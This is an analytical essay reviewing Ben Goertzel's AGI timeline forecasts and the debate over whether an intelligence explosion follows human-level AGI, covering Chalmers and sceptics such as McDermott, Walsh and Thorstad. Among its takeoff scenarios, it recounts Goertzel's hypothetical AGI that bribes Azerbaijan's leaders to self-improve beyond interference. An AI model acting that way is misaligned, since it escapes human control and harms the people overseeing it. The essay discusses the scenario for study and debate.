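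His other statements from those years were more cautious. In the talk published in 2007, he proposed 2020 as a date by which computer science could "quite possibly" produce powerful AGI, though he thought Novamente might do it within five years if it got enough funding and everything went right. He said that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when. According to Proulx, in the journal article of the same year he said only that AGI was difficult but perhaps achievable within our lifetimes.

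By 2015 Goertzel expected human-level AGI in one to two decades. He gave this estimate in *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name. Most experts in the surveys Bostrom cited expected human-level AGI this century, on average around the middle. Bostrom thought radically superhuman AGI would follow within years rather than decades. Goertzel agreed, and put the time from a human-level machine to a singularity at significantly less than Kurzweil's 16 years.

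He made his next well-known forecast at a conference in Panama on 1 March 2024. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* quoted him as saying that human-level AGI within three to eight years seemed "quite plausible". He thought 2029 or 2030 most likely. He gave the same range in an interview with Koetsier, *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, where he defined AGI as a machine with the general intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day", which is a higher bar than average human ability.

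In 2026 Goertzel debated Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and is much more worried about AI. In the transcript, which Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel again accepts 2029 as a good estimate for human-level AGI, though he says it could be 2027 or 2032. He still doesn't expect language models to get there by themselves, but he thinks the other necessary ideas already exist in older AI research and that the remaining work is mostly combining them properly.

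| When he said it | Human-level AGI | What would follow | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2009 | No separate date | A positive singularity by 2016, if people really tried | Did not happen |
| Early 2007 | By 2020, or about 2012 with enough money for Novamente | No date | Did not happen |
| 2015 | Between 2025 and 2035 | A singularity in much less than 16 years | Still open |
| March 2024 | Between 2027 and 2032 | Radically superhuman AGI within a few years | Still open |
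| 2026 | About 2029 | Significantly superhuman AGI within 6 to 12 months | Still open |

Goertzel defends his early dates by saying that people didn't try. He told Shapira that governments and large companies put few resources into AGI until ChatGPT impressed them, and that trillion-dollar companies are now working on it. This defence is partly fair, because the title of his talk included the condition that people really try, and three full-time programmers are a small effort. But nobody can say how much effort would have counted as really trying, so the defence would work equally well for any other date. His later forecasts don't have this condition, so he will have been wrong if 2032 passes without human-level AGI.

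Goertzel remembers his early forecasts as more cautious than the records show. He told Shapira that the talk was about "Human Level AGI in 10 Years", but the surviving titles refer to a positive singularity, which is a much stronger claim. He gave several talks in that period, however, and may have meant a different one. He also said he had agreed with Kurzweil about 2029 from the start. That is hard to reconcile with a talk in which he announced that he would take a "potshot" at Kurzweil's predictions and then proposed 2020. The best reading is that 2016 and 2020 were the dates he thought a serious effort could achieve, and 2029 was the date he actually expected.

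Goertzel's forecasts have been steadier since 2015. His 2024 range falls within his 2015 range, and his preferred year barely changed between 2024 and 2026. His agreement with Kurzweil adds little support for his date, though, because he uses Kurzweil's trends as evidence for it.

### From years to months

Goertzel now expects superintelligence to follow AGI sooner than he used to. In his blog post *Semihard Takeoff* (September 2014), he described a "hard takeoff" as unlikely. In that scenario, an AGI goes from below human level to far above it in about five minutes, but he thought anyone watching the machine would probably notice it ordering a lot of hardware or using the network in strange ways. He expected a "semihard" takeoff lasting a few years and involving many people and institutions. He pointed out that even five years from toddler level to human level, and five more to superhuman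 level, would be extremely sudden on the scale of human history.

By 2026 he expected a massive increase in capability within 6 to 12 months of human-level AGI, and an AGI "way superhuman" one or two years after that. He described how it might go:

1. The AGI rewrites its own software and becomes 10 to 100 times as efficient on the same hardware. Goertzel thinks there is plenty of room for this, since even a standard operating system is far from optimized by the standards of a very advanced AI.
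2. Meanwhile, it makes modest changes to existing chip factories so that their chips suit AGI better. After another year or two, this might bring a further hundredfold improvement.
3. At some point it may invent an entirely new type of hardware.

If the gains from software and chips multiply, the machine gets 1,000 to 10,000 times as much useful computation from the same resources. Goertzel didn't say how much more intelligent that would make it. The figures are his impressions of what ought to be possible, and he gave no measurements to support them.

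The reason he gives for a slower transition has also changed. In 2014 he thought people would notice a hard takeoff and an AGI would find it safer to work through human institutions for a few years. In 2026 he told Shapira that his "only reason" for expecting 6 to 12 months rather than a week was that the AGI might be wary of changing itself radically. He said he would be careful too if he could upgrade his own brain with a soldering iron. He had made a similar exception in Panama, where he predicted radically superhuman AGI within a few years unless the AGI held back its own development out of conservatism.

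An AGI's caution about changing itself is a weak reason to expect a slow transition. An AGI could test each change on a copy of itself and keep the original, which a person can't easily do. Goertzel's own 2015 article also contains a good argument against relying on this caution. He suggested that the drive for self-preservation, which many writers expect in any advanced AI, may only be a human or biological trait that we project onto machines. He added that if AGIs ever competed for power, those willing to create successors very different from themselves would probably beat those that insisted on staying the same. By that reasoning, a cautious AGI would slow the transition only if it had no bolder competitors.

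### Novella's objections

The neurologist Steven Novella replied to the Panama forecast within a week, in *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024). He describes himself as a non-expert who follows AI closely. His reply went through Goertzel's three lines of evidence: Kurzweil's models, the recent progress of language models, and Goertzel's own work on OpenCog Hyperon.

Novella thinks the first two are much the same argument, since both extrapolate from rapid growth. Some technologies grow quickly for a while and then hit an obstacle or reach their peak. Commercial flights are no faster than they were 50 years ago, and the expected hydrogen economy never arrived. He thinks each technology needs its own detailed analysis, and that even this works only for a limited time.

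Novella found Hyperon more persuasive because it is a specific plan to combine many AI systems that each handle a different part of thinking, which he believes is basically how our brains work. But nobody knows whether connecting such systems would produce general intelligence or just a lot of narrow programs running side by side, so he called it a "huge leap" to expect AGI from this in a few years. He guessed it would take 20 to 30 years. Goertzel had also said that he could be wrong, and that AGI might need something like a quantum computer with a million qubits. Novella considered this a damning admission that the extrapolations meant very little.

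That last point seems too harsh, because a forecaster who names something that could prove him wrong is being honest. But if Goertzel takes the possibility seriously, his range should probably extend well past 2032. Novella also misread the forecast. He took three to eight years as the time until superintelligence, while Goertzel, in the passage quoted, applied that range to human-level AGI and allowed a few more years for what comes after. Correcting this doesn't help Goertzel much, because Novella doubted that even AGI would arrive so soon.

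Novella argued that an AGI couldn't become superintelligent just by writing better code, because hardware and the supply of training data would also limit it. Two years later, Goertzel partly answered this argument when speaking to Shapira, though he wasn't addressing Novella. He expects large gains from software before any new hardware is needed, and then further gains from adapting existing factories. He said less about data. Novella also expects AGI to arrive suddenly and take people by surprise, so the two disagree more about when it will arrive than about how suddenly.

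### What a fast transition would mean for the risk

Many people who expect a fast transition fear that it would kill everyone. Bostrom's book describes a takeoff so quick that nobody notices anything unusual until "the game is already lost". Goertzel objected that this wording assumes the new machine will be bad for people. He thought a fast transition might just as well lead to a wonderful future, or to an AGI that goes off into space and ignores us.

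He otherwise agreed with much of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky believe, including that superintelligence is very likely possible, that self-improving machines are a likely way to get it, and that people would find its behaviour very hard to predict. He also accepted that an AGI free to modify itself would probably drop its original goals, but he didn't think human extinction was the probable result. His main complaint was that both writers show a disaster to be possible and then write as if they had shown it to be likely. They point out that few of all possible minds would care about people. Goertzel replied that engineers will design and teach a mind rather than pick one at random, and he thought this would shape its descendants too.

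Goertzel worries more about the danger from people. An AGI at about human level would still need human help, so it would make deals, and some people would ask it for things that harm others. *Semihard Takeoff* gives the example of how this might happen with an AGI that makes a fortune on the financial markets, buys off the leaders of Azerbaijan and continues improving itself there without interference. The country attacks nobody and acquires nuclear weapons, so no other state dares to intervene. Goertzel isn't sure that this would be a bad outcome. He would trust a well-designed AGI more than a national government that had the world's smartest near-human machine.

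His remedy, which he had proposed by 2012 and defended again in 2015, was an "AGI Nanny" that would temporarily protect humanity from its own dangerous technologies while more advanced AGI emerged at a measured pace. It resembles the AI Big Brother and Singularity Steward in his 2007 list. He admitted that it would be a kind of police state, but thought that compassionate ethics and an end to scarcity would make it very different from past ones. He saw little value in stopping AGI research alone, because AGI could also help defend people against other dangerous technologies. He thought that stopping all of these technologies at once would take a global police state, and that even this would probably fail.

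By 2026 Goertzel's fear was more specific. He told Shapira that the riskiest time would be between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when political leaders might each control an AGI and use it against the others. Each AGI would then have to improve itself faster than its rivals, and the caution he counts on to slow the transition would become a disadvantage. When asked how likely doom was, he said "π percent" because he likes the number, and added that nobody has a rational way to estimate the probability.

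He had also become more hopeful about an AGI's goals. In 2015 he had thought an AGI would probably abandon its original goals. Now he said he had worked out a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that an AGI that starts out compassionate and has the right design will probably stay compassionate as it modifies itself. Both views can be true if compassion survives while more specific goals change, but then much depends on the "right design". He admitted that he had not managed to convince himself that an AGI with bad values would develop good ones.

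Goertzel doesn't want AGI to upgrade itself at the maximum speed, although his position would seem to favour making the dangerous period as short as possible. He does want people to reach AGI sooner. When Shapira asked whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research, he said yes, because he thinks his own group can reach AGI first and would keep its lead if everyone sped up equally.

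## The case that an intelligence explosion would follow AGI

Goertzel's forecasts all assume that a human-level AGI would become far more intelligent. He argues for this most fully in a 2011 essay with Loosemore, republished in 2012 as a chapter in an academic collection. Both are AGI researchers, but they use only general considerations, not their own designs, so an outsider can judge the argument about as well as they can.

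The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody builds a self-understanding AGI.
2. This AGI can do the work of the best human AI researchers.
3. It can become more intelligent, either through a better design or by running on faster hardware.
4. No bottleneck stops this before the AGI is 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a person.
5. So intelligence very probably rises to 100H or 1,000H.

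Loosemore and Goertzel assume premise 1. They think people will probably build such an AGI, but they treat whether and when as a separate debate. Premise 2 comes from their definition of a self-understanding AGI. For premise 3, they point out that hardware has long been getting faster. They consider faster hardware a more reliable route than better ways of thinking, which might run into limits nobody understands yet. They devote most of the essay to premise 4, which they defend by going through a list of possible bottlenecks.

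The argument also assumes that someone would put the AGI to work. Loosemore and Goertzel think that technical advances now attract publicity and money so quickly that nobody would leave a working AGI unused, even though people were slow to see the full potential of the telephone and the phonograph. They don't discuss whether the AGI itself might be unwilling, like the selfish machine that Good imagined.

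### An explosion that could take a century

Loosemore and Goertzel measure the intelligence explosion from the AGI's first day at an AI laboratory, so the years of building and training it don't count, even if AI tools are already speeding up the work. In a May 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel said that some technical jobs that would once have taken him five days now took one. Under the rule he and Loosemore use, this speedup is still part of the build-up, because people do the original thinking.

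The rule usefully separates whether anyone can build an AGI from what would happen next. But it assumes that AGI will arrive on an identifiable day. If machines take over research one task at a time, a laboratory might automate most of its work, and much of the speed-up might be over, before anyone could say that the qualified AGI had arrived.

They are much less strict about how long the explosion can last. Even a rise from 1H to 1,000H over a century, they decide, would still be "an explosion of sorts". At present, the only new minds people can create are babies, at 1H. Minds that create more powerful minds would be something new, and would make history very different however slowly the process went.

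A thousandfold rise in a century is one doubling every ten years, or about 7 per cent a year. Some national economies have grown that fast for decades, and computers have improved considerably faster for much of their history. So the claim that an explosion is probable is far weaker than the claim that a singularity would come quickly. Someone who expects AGI to improve gradually for a hundred years, with people following every step, could accept the essay's conclusion.

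In the abstract of the 2012 chapter, Loosemore and Goertzel go further and expect a "relatively rapid" series of increasingly intelligent systems and the rapid emergence of dramatically superhuman ones. This is closer to what most people mean by an intelligence explosion, but it needs an argument about speed as well as an argument that nothing will stop the process.

### Scarce supercomputers or ordinary computers

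Loosemore and Goertzel think the speed of an intelligence explosion would depend mostly on the hardware the first AGI needs. If it needs an unusual and extremely expensive supercomputer, and the owners move slowly, its intelligence might take five years to double. If it consists of open-source software on ordinary hardware, its intelligence might double in only two months with more machines and a modest number of software changes. They think the underlying process would be much the same in both cases, although the slower one would give governments, companies and individuals more time to adapt.

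They don't say how long later doublings would take. If every doubling took as long as the first, the totals would be:

| Time to double | Time from 1H to 100H | Time from 1H to 1,000H |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years (the century-long climb) | 66 years | 100 years |
| 5 years (scarce supercomputer) | 33 years | 50 years |
| 2 months (ordinary hardware) | 13 months | 20 months |

The *AI takeoff* page on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, defines a hard takeoff as one that happens within minutes, days or months. Even the two-month case barely fits that definition, and it is about equally close to the semihard takeoff of a few years that Goertzel described in 2014. Loosemore and Goertzel expect improvements to help produce further improvements, so later doublings might be quicker, but they might also be slower if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

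Hardware matters so much in this account because software is easy to copy. A human expert takes decades to train, and the next generation has to start from scratch. Once a single AGI had become a world expert in some field, its owners could copy it and have a community of experts at once, if they had enough machines. Loosemore and Goertzel thought a massive effort might produce hundreds of world-class supercomputers, but probably not a million in a couple of years.

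The two-month case includes a doubtful step. Twice as much hardware can run twice as many copies of the AGI, but two equally good physicists are not the same as one who is twice as intelligent. Extra machines raise the AGI's own level only if it can use them to think faster or better, and the essay doesn't explain how it would.

The five-year case also has a weakness, because an AGI that takes a supercomputer to create may still be easy to copy. Training a large language model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained one usually has enough machines to run a great many copies, and the same could be true of AGI.

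### Sandberg's bottlenecks

The list of bottlenecks comes from the futurist Anders Sandberg, who posted it to a mailing group in January 2011. At a workshop on intelligence explosions he had just attended, he was struck by how confident people were about the speed of self-improvement. Some thought it would be so fast that the winner would take everything, while others expected it to be slow enough for several superintelligences to emerge. He named seven things that might limit the speed: economic growth, investment, experiments, software complexity, hardware demand, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays. He then asked which would limit self-improvement most, and how anyone could find out.

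Sandberg asked how fast intelligence could increase. Loosemore and Goertzel treat his list of bottlenecks as a case against an explosion, and try to show that no item on it would prevent one. But a bottleneck that doesn't prevent an explosion could still stretch it from two years to fifty.

Their reply on growth and investment is convincing about money. Japan's economy was fairly stagnant when they wrote, but they had no doubt that its government and companies would fund any powerful AGI that somebody demonstrated. Rival states would join in, as in the space race, and an AGI able to improve its own software could also earn money by improving other people's. They admitted that investment in AGI was weak in 2011 but didn't believe it would stay weak. Companies worth trillions of dollars are now working on AGI, which suggests that their prediction was right.

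But money can't buy chips from a factory that hasn't been built, so plentiful investment may just make hardware the next bottleneck. The reply also fits badly with the five-year case. If governments would do all they could to get ahead of each other, it is hard to see why the owners of the first AGI would move slowly.

An AGI might understand its own program but find it too complicated to improve. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that it could develop faster hardware instead. They also think that an AGI that understood its software as well as a human programmer does could improve it more than people had, because it could connect directly to programming tools.

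Goertzel went further in the 2025 podcast, guessing that an AGI would become at least ten times as intelligent just by rewriting its own software, the first step in the account he later gave Shapira. The software may well waste a lot of computation, but an AGI can only remove that waste once. It would then need two more tenfold gains from somewhere else to get from 10H to 1,000H. A program that wastes less computation also isn't necessarily better at thinking.

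Loosemore and Goertzel's largest concession is that a shortage of machines would slow the early stages if the first AGI needs a supercomputer. They expect costs to fall, so that people can run more copies, which would then help design better hardware. This loop seems plausible, but each round requires making new chips. They don't estimate how long a round would take, so the early stages might last two years or thirty.

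Goertzel told the Future of Life Institute's interviewer that the need for more chips wouldn't slow the transition to superintelligence, because he thought better software would be enough. He didn't expect a shortage of training data to matter either, because language models already have far more data than he does and are still less generally intelligent. This comparison shows that a mind can manage with less data, but not that anyone knows how to build such a mind.

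Bandwidth, the amount of information a channel can carry, could be a problem either between AGIs or inside one. Between AGIs, Loosemore and Goertzel think it would matter only if some of them sat idle while waiting for a free channel, which seems unlikely when researchers can divide the work into so many parts. This argument covers channel capacity but not the coordination of a large project. Human research teams often hold each other up even though email is almost instant, because one group needs another's result before it can start.

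Bandwidth inside an AGI is the more serious problem. Suppose every item in its working memory needs a direct link to every other item. 100 items need 4,950 links and 200 items need 19,900, so doubling the memory roughly quadruples the wiring. Loosemore and Goertzel admit that something like this could limit an AGI's depth of thought, but they reply that its speed could increase by several orders of magnitude first. Neurons are so slow that a brain-like machine running at their speed would exchange signals only about once every millisecond.

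They answer the light-speed objection in a similar way. Evolution had to build brains from fluid-filled tubes and slow molecular gates, and they think a thousandfold speed-up from switching to silicon and copper is a conservative estimate. Light-speed delays would prevent this speed-up only if the brain's design happened to be near two separate limits at once, which they find implausible.

A rough calculation supports them as long as the machine is compact. A brain-like machine that ran 1,000 times as fast as a brain would exchange signals every microsecond. Light travels about 300 metres in that time, so the delay would not be a problem in a machine the size of a room. But a message between London and New York takes at least 19 milliseconds, which would seem like 19 seconds to a mind running at that speed. Such delays would hamper a single AGI spread across several continents, but would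 hardly affect a group of separate AGIs that sent each other reports.

Loosemore and Goertzel add an objection of their own, that human-level intelligence may require quantum computing. They see no evidence that the brain uses it, and think that if it did, people would only have to wait a little longer for the right hardware. The objection is about whether and when anyone can build an AGI, but they had already assumed that someone would.

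The replies on software complexity, bandwidth and light delays all rely on making hardware faster. If running a mind 1,000 times as fast makes it worth 1,000H, one reliable way to speed it up is enough. But if slow experiments or other delays would leave such a mind waiting most of the time, all three replies are much weaker.

The essay is also inconsistent about how certain its conclusion is. Early on, Loosemore and Goertzel warn that so many factors interact that the least expected one may set the pace, and that people should therefore be wary of firm conclusions. By the end, they say that the step from a self-understanding AGI to an explosion "should not presently be a subject of serious doubt". Answering the known objections one at a time can't justify that much confidence, especially if the earlier warning is right.

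### Does the definition assume the conclusion?

The definition of a self-understanding AGI requires only that it be as good as the best human researchers at improving the design of intelligent systems. One more researcher of that quality wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, so Loosemore and Goertzel haven't assumed what they are trying to prove. An explosion would also require something else, such as copying, faster hardware or a better design, and their essay argues for each of these separately.

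But the definition does leave out a hard step. Getting from an AGI that can run a household to one that matches the best researchers might take a year or fifty years, and the definition only counts time after that.

In a commentary published with the 2012 chapter, the professional futurist Peter Bishop questioned the premise that an AGI would understand its own design. He left the technical details to others and examined the assumptions, because he held that each plausible alternative to an assumption gives another possible future. He pointed out that people don't understand the design of their own minds, so an AGI might not understand its own either. If the AGI were a neural network, it would have no program in the usual sense, and he thought it would be "literally impossible" to understand why it made its judgments.

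Bishop wrote this before neural networks took over AI research, and he identified a real problem. Even the people who build today's large networks can't fully explain the judgments those networks make. "Literally impossible" is too strong, since researchers can work out some of what happens inside a network. More importantly, engineers routinely improve networks without understanding their individual judgments, by changing the training method, the data or the overall layout and testing whether the result is better. An AGI could do the same to itself. Loosemore and Goertzel therefore seem to be wrong that self-understanding is an absolute prerequisite, but their argument doesn't need that requirement.

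Bishop also thought that a group of AGIs working together was more likely to start an explosion than one massive machine. This does little to weaken the essay's argument, because copying is already central to it.

His last objection was that Loosemore and Goertzel never say how fast an explosion has to be. He accepted that machine intelligence would very probably go on developing after the first AGI, but wrote only "Who knows?" about whether that development would be explosive. The only precedent would be people creating an AGI, which will have taken them about 50,000 years, and he thought it quite a stretch to go from there to 100H in a short but unspecified time.

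The figure of 50,000 years is a poor guide, since for nearly all of that time nobody had a computer or was trying to build a thinking machine. But Bishop's complaint about the missing definition is fair, because a critic can't show that an explosion will be too slow if even a century counts as fast enough.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers had published a more careful argument a year before the essay. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

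1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every step has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or machines that don't want successors. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thinks years would also be a reasonable estimate for the later steps, but chose the longer periods to be safe. His conclusion therefore allows nearly as much time as Loosemore and Goertzel's.

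Chalmers's second premise covers the gap in Good's argument between a machine as intelligent as a person and one more intelligent than everybody. It relies on extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But programs and learning methods nearly always leave room for improvement, so if people create AI in one of those ways, they should be able to make something better soon afterwards.

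This argument doesn't require a machine that understands itself. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing a mind beyond the human level would take complete self-knowledge. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a later reply to 26 articles about his argument, answered that machine learning and artificial evolution could follow a route quite different from the one that produced human intelligence, so the designers wouldn't need complete self-knowledge. This also answers Bishop's objection.

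The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, and each machine designs another 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the 49th machine will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the makers. But if the gains halve each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, no machine in the series will ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the makers. Each generation improves on the last in both cases, so an explosion doesn't follow merely from machines being able to design better machines.

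Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thinks the thesis is plausible. He argues that small differences between designers can lead to enormous differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer without being vastly more intelligent than the average person, who designs nothing similar. Chalmers also doubts that the designers would get stuck at a point where no small change helps, because a mind can be varied in a great many ways and an intelligent designer can also jump straight to a quite different design.

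The example of Turing is weaker than it looks. It shows that a better designer can produce a much more important invention, but the thesis requires the invention itself to be a better designer than its inventor, and Turing's computer wasn't. Others were working on similar ideas at the time, which suggests that the state of the field mattered as well as Turing's intelligence.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed the weakness more clearly with a parody. A superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggested that proportionality may fail for teaching because pupils' brains have limited capacity. A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that AI design has no such limit,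 but that claim needs its own evidence.

Chalmers's argument also doesn't need a single measure of intelligence, which helps because H is undefined. It needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and that is linked to other abilities people care about. Goertzel praised this point in his 2015 review, writing that "intelligence" can be a confusing mixture of abilities and the argument still works, as long as technology can keep raising some of the important ones. Chalmers adds that an explosion wouldn't have to start at human level. A machine that was poor at most things but could design a better version of itself might start one, so the specialist AI researcher missing from Goertzel's five levels could do so without being an AGI.

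The two arguments differ most over speed. For Loosemore and Goertzel, a mind that runs at 1,000 times human speed is a 1,000H mind, while Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. Faster hardware alone, their most reliable route to an explosion, would therefore not produce an intelligence explosion in Chalmers's sense. He calls the result a "speed explosion", which could happen with or without an intelligence explosion. A speed explosion could continue without the proportionality thesis, which an intelligence explosion requires.

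Loosemore and Goertzel never state that thesis. They argue that a lack of money, chips or bandwidth won't stop the process, but even if an AGI had plenty of all three, each improvement could still be smaller than the last. Chalmers states the thesis as a premise but doesn't claim to have proved it. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 articles focused on it, since he suspected that the success of his argument might largely depend on it. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also identifies the returns from reinvesting intelligence as the key issue. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis are scientifically implausible.

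## The sceptics, from McDermott to the present

Thorstad's paper belongs to a dispute that began soon after Kurzweil's book came out. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, attacked the book's reasoning in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), and Goertzel answered him a year later in the same journal. Much of the field shared McDermott's doubts. In 2006, at a Dartmouth College conference on fifty years of AI, the organisers asked the audience how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom later published the answers in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of 123 votes, 50 were for "never" and 50 for "more than 50 years".

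### McDermott's objections and Goertzel's replies

McDermott complained that Kurzweil never proves his conclusion. Extending the curves of past progress shows what would happen if they continued, but not that they will. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, Goertzel replied that nobody can prove such a claim about the future, and that Kurzweil had done an excellent job of working out one plausible scenario. This reply defends Kurzweil's scenario better than it defends his dates, 2029 and 2045. By naming dates, he claims more than plausibility, so McDermott's complaint still applies to them.

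The curves are also open to doubt. Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions Theodore Modis, who argued that a logistic curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, fits the data better than an exponential one. On his curve, the growth of complexity in the universe should have peaked around 1990. That seems early, since most of the web came later. The two curves look nearly the same until growth starts to slow, so a good fit to past data doesn't show which one the future will follow.

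McDermott's second objection was that copying a brain doesn't explain it. An emulation could work perfectly and still be as mysterious as the original, just as a person can photocopy a book in a language they can't read. Goertzel thought researchers would learn much more from an emulation than from a living brain, because they could record every part of it and rerun it after changing one thing. Both are partly right. Researchers already have that kind of access to neural networks, and it has helped them understand the networks, but not fully. Learning how intelligence works from emulations, as Kurzweil planned, could therefore take a long time.

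The third objection is more serious. McDermott thought the argument for self-improvement was circular, because it takes for granted a machine that understands intelligence well enough to improve its own. Goertzel replied with a chain of minds:

1. People build M1, which understands enough about intelligence to build a somewhat better mind, M2.
2. M2 understands enough to build M3.
3. M3 builds M4, and so on.

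No mind in the chain has to understand itself completely, and M1 doesn't need any idea of how M10 will work. Goertzel compared this with the scientific community, which improves its own methods even though no scientist understands all of science. Nobody in 1700 could have designed a modern laboratory, but each generation could train and equip the next.

The chain answers the charge of circularity, since it needs much less than complete self-understanding. It shows that repeated improvement is possible, but not that it would be fast. If M1 takes one year to build M2, and each later mind takes twice as long as the one before, every mind does what Goertzel requires of it, yet M10 arrives after 511 years. The chain also assumes that each mind's extra ability is enough for the next, harder job, which is close to assuming Chalmers's proportionality thesis. The comparison with science doesn't show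 that improvement would be fast either, because science has improved itself for centuries at a pace people could follow.

McDermott's last objection was that nothing supports improvement "without limit". He is right if the phrase is taken literally, since the chain of improvements could stop anywhere. But a singularity doesn't require unlimited improvement. Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer turned brain researcher, made a similar objection, which appears in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies from the LessWrong forum. He argued that if a computer could design faster computers, progress might accelerate for a while, but it would end at the physical limits on how big and fast computers can be. The reply there is that such limits exist but leave room for enough intelligence to transform the solar system. That claim is bolder than the argument requires,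 because the limits only have to be far above human level. Hawkins gives no reason to think they are close to it.

The same collection includes the complaint that the whole subject has too much theory and too little evidence. The reply is that the existing papers indeed aren't enough and that more research is needed. McDermott's first objection left the debate in roughly the same position.

### Walsh's list

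Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, listed the technical objections in 2016. As Everitt and colleagues summarize it, he claims that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable, which leaves open whether machines will ever surpass people. One objection uses the example of a fast-thinking dog, much like Vinge's. The others concern measurement, the human level, and the difficulty of improving intelligence.

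The same progress can look explosive or ordinary, depending on the scale used to measure it. A machine that goes from 1H to 10H to 100H to 1,000H at equal intervals is improving exponentially, but its progress is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which gives every tenfold rise the same length. Since H has no agreed definition, neither scale is the correct one. This is a good objection to claims about how fast "intelligence" will grow, but it matters less for claims about effects, such as a machine curing most diseases in a year, because people could observe those without measuring its intelligence.

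Walsh also asks why the human level should be a threshold. Human-level intelligence wasn't a goal of evolution, and nothing obvious happens to a learning program as it passes the ability of an average adult. The physicist Max Tegmark partly answers this by arguing that people can redesign only their knowledge and skills, while an AGI could also redesign its hardware. A simpler answer is that human researchers currently improve AI, so a machine as good at it as they are could help. But that would make the threshold skill at AI research rather than general human ability.

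Walsh also distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to get better at it, which he calls meta-intelligence. A chess champion, for example, may have no idea how to design a chess program. This is a reason to think that an AGI that understands itself might be much harder to build than an ordinary one.

Computational complexity is the most technical item on his list. Some problems become so much harder as they grow that faster machines barely help. If each element added to a problem doubles the work, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more elements in the same time. If designing better minds is a problem of this kind, even much faster computers would improve the designs only slightly.

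But AI designers rarely need a perfect solution. Finding the shortest route through thousands of cities is very hard, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day by accepting ones slightly longer than the shortest. People also designed today's AI systems without exactly solving any impossibly large problem. Complexity would be a decisive obstacle only if even good designs were that hard to find, and nobody has shown that they are.

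Walsh's remaining objections are that intelligence may have an upper limit and that returns may diminish. Everitt and colleagues answer the first by citing Bostrom's suggestion that an AGI might think up to a million times as fast as a person, and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. That speed would matter even if the machine were no cleverer than people, provided that mental work was the bottleneck to progress. They find Walsh's list of objections far from conclusive, but they also report little consensus about what would follow AGI.

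### Thorstad and the burden of proof

Walsh shows that an explosion might not happen, and Thorstad argues further that there is good reason not to expect one. He argues against a demanding version of the hypothesis, in which machines improve their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate for a sustained period and quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

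Thorstad thinks that a claim as unusual as the singularity hypothesis needs very strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down. Good ideas usually become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. A process with many steps can go no faster than its slowest step. Chips and energy run into physical constraints. Steady gains in performance have often required exponential growth in resources, as in computer chess. Thorstad then argues that Chalmers and Bostrom, the two philosophers who defend the hypothesis at greatest length, don't give enough evidence to overcome these reasons for doubt.

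These reasons are stronger together than separately. A defender of the explosion might find a way around hardware limits, for example, but would still have to explain why ideas wouldn't become harder to find.

There are two good replies to Thorstad. First, each of his examples comes from a world in which the number of human researchers grows slowly. If every better AI system adds far more researchers, or better ones, the extra effort might more than offset the extra difficulty. Second, his argument is mainly about sustained growth, and a short burst could be enough to matter. A machine that improved a hundredfold in three years and then stopped would still have changed the world. His criticism largely doesn't apply to Loosemore and Goertzel's century-long rise, because that rise doesn't need to be fast or to accelerate.

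### Hall's community of machines

J. Storrs Hall is only partly sceptical. In *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), he accepts that machines could improve themselves indefinitely, but he expects this to start later and go more slowly than Vinge and Bostrom feared.

Hall begins with what some AI researchers call the "bootstrap fallacy". For decades they had built programs that were supposed to improve themselves, but all of them eventually stopped improving, including the most famous, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which seemed to work well at first. Many concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit. Hall agrees that the evidence is unequivocal for those programs, but asks whether it applies to every possible one.

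Hall's answer depends on whether there is a level of ability above which a learner can go on improving forever. Chimpanzees are clearly below it, because they will never create a chimpanzee-level AI. An individual person may be just below it, since people get stuck in their ways and eventually die. But Hall sees no upper limit on what the scientific community can learn. Anyone who can build one machine of human-level intelligence can build many and have them work as a scientific community, so machines should be able to improve without limit.

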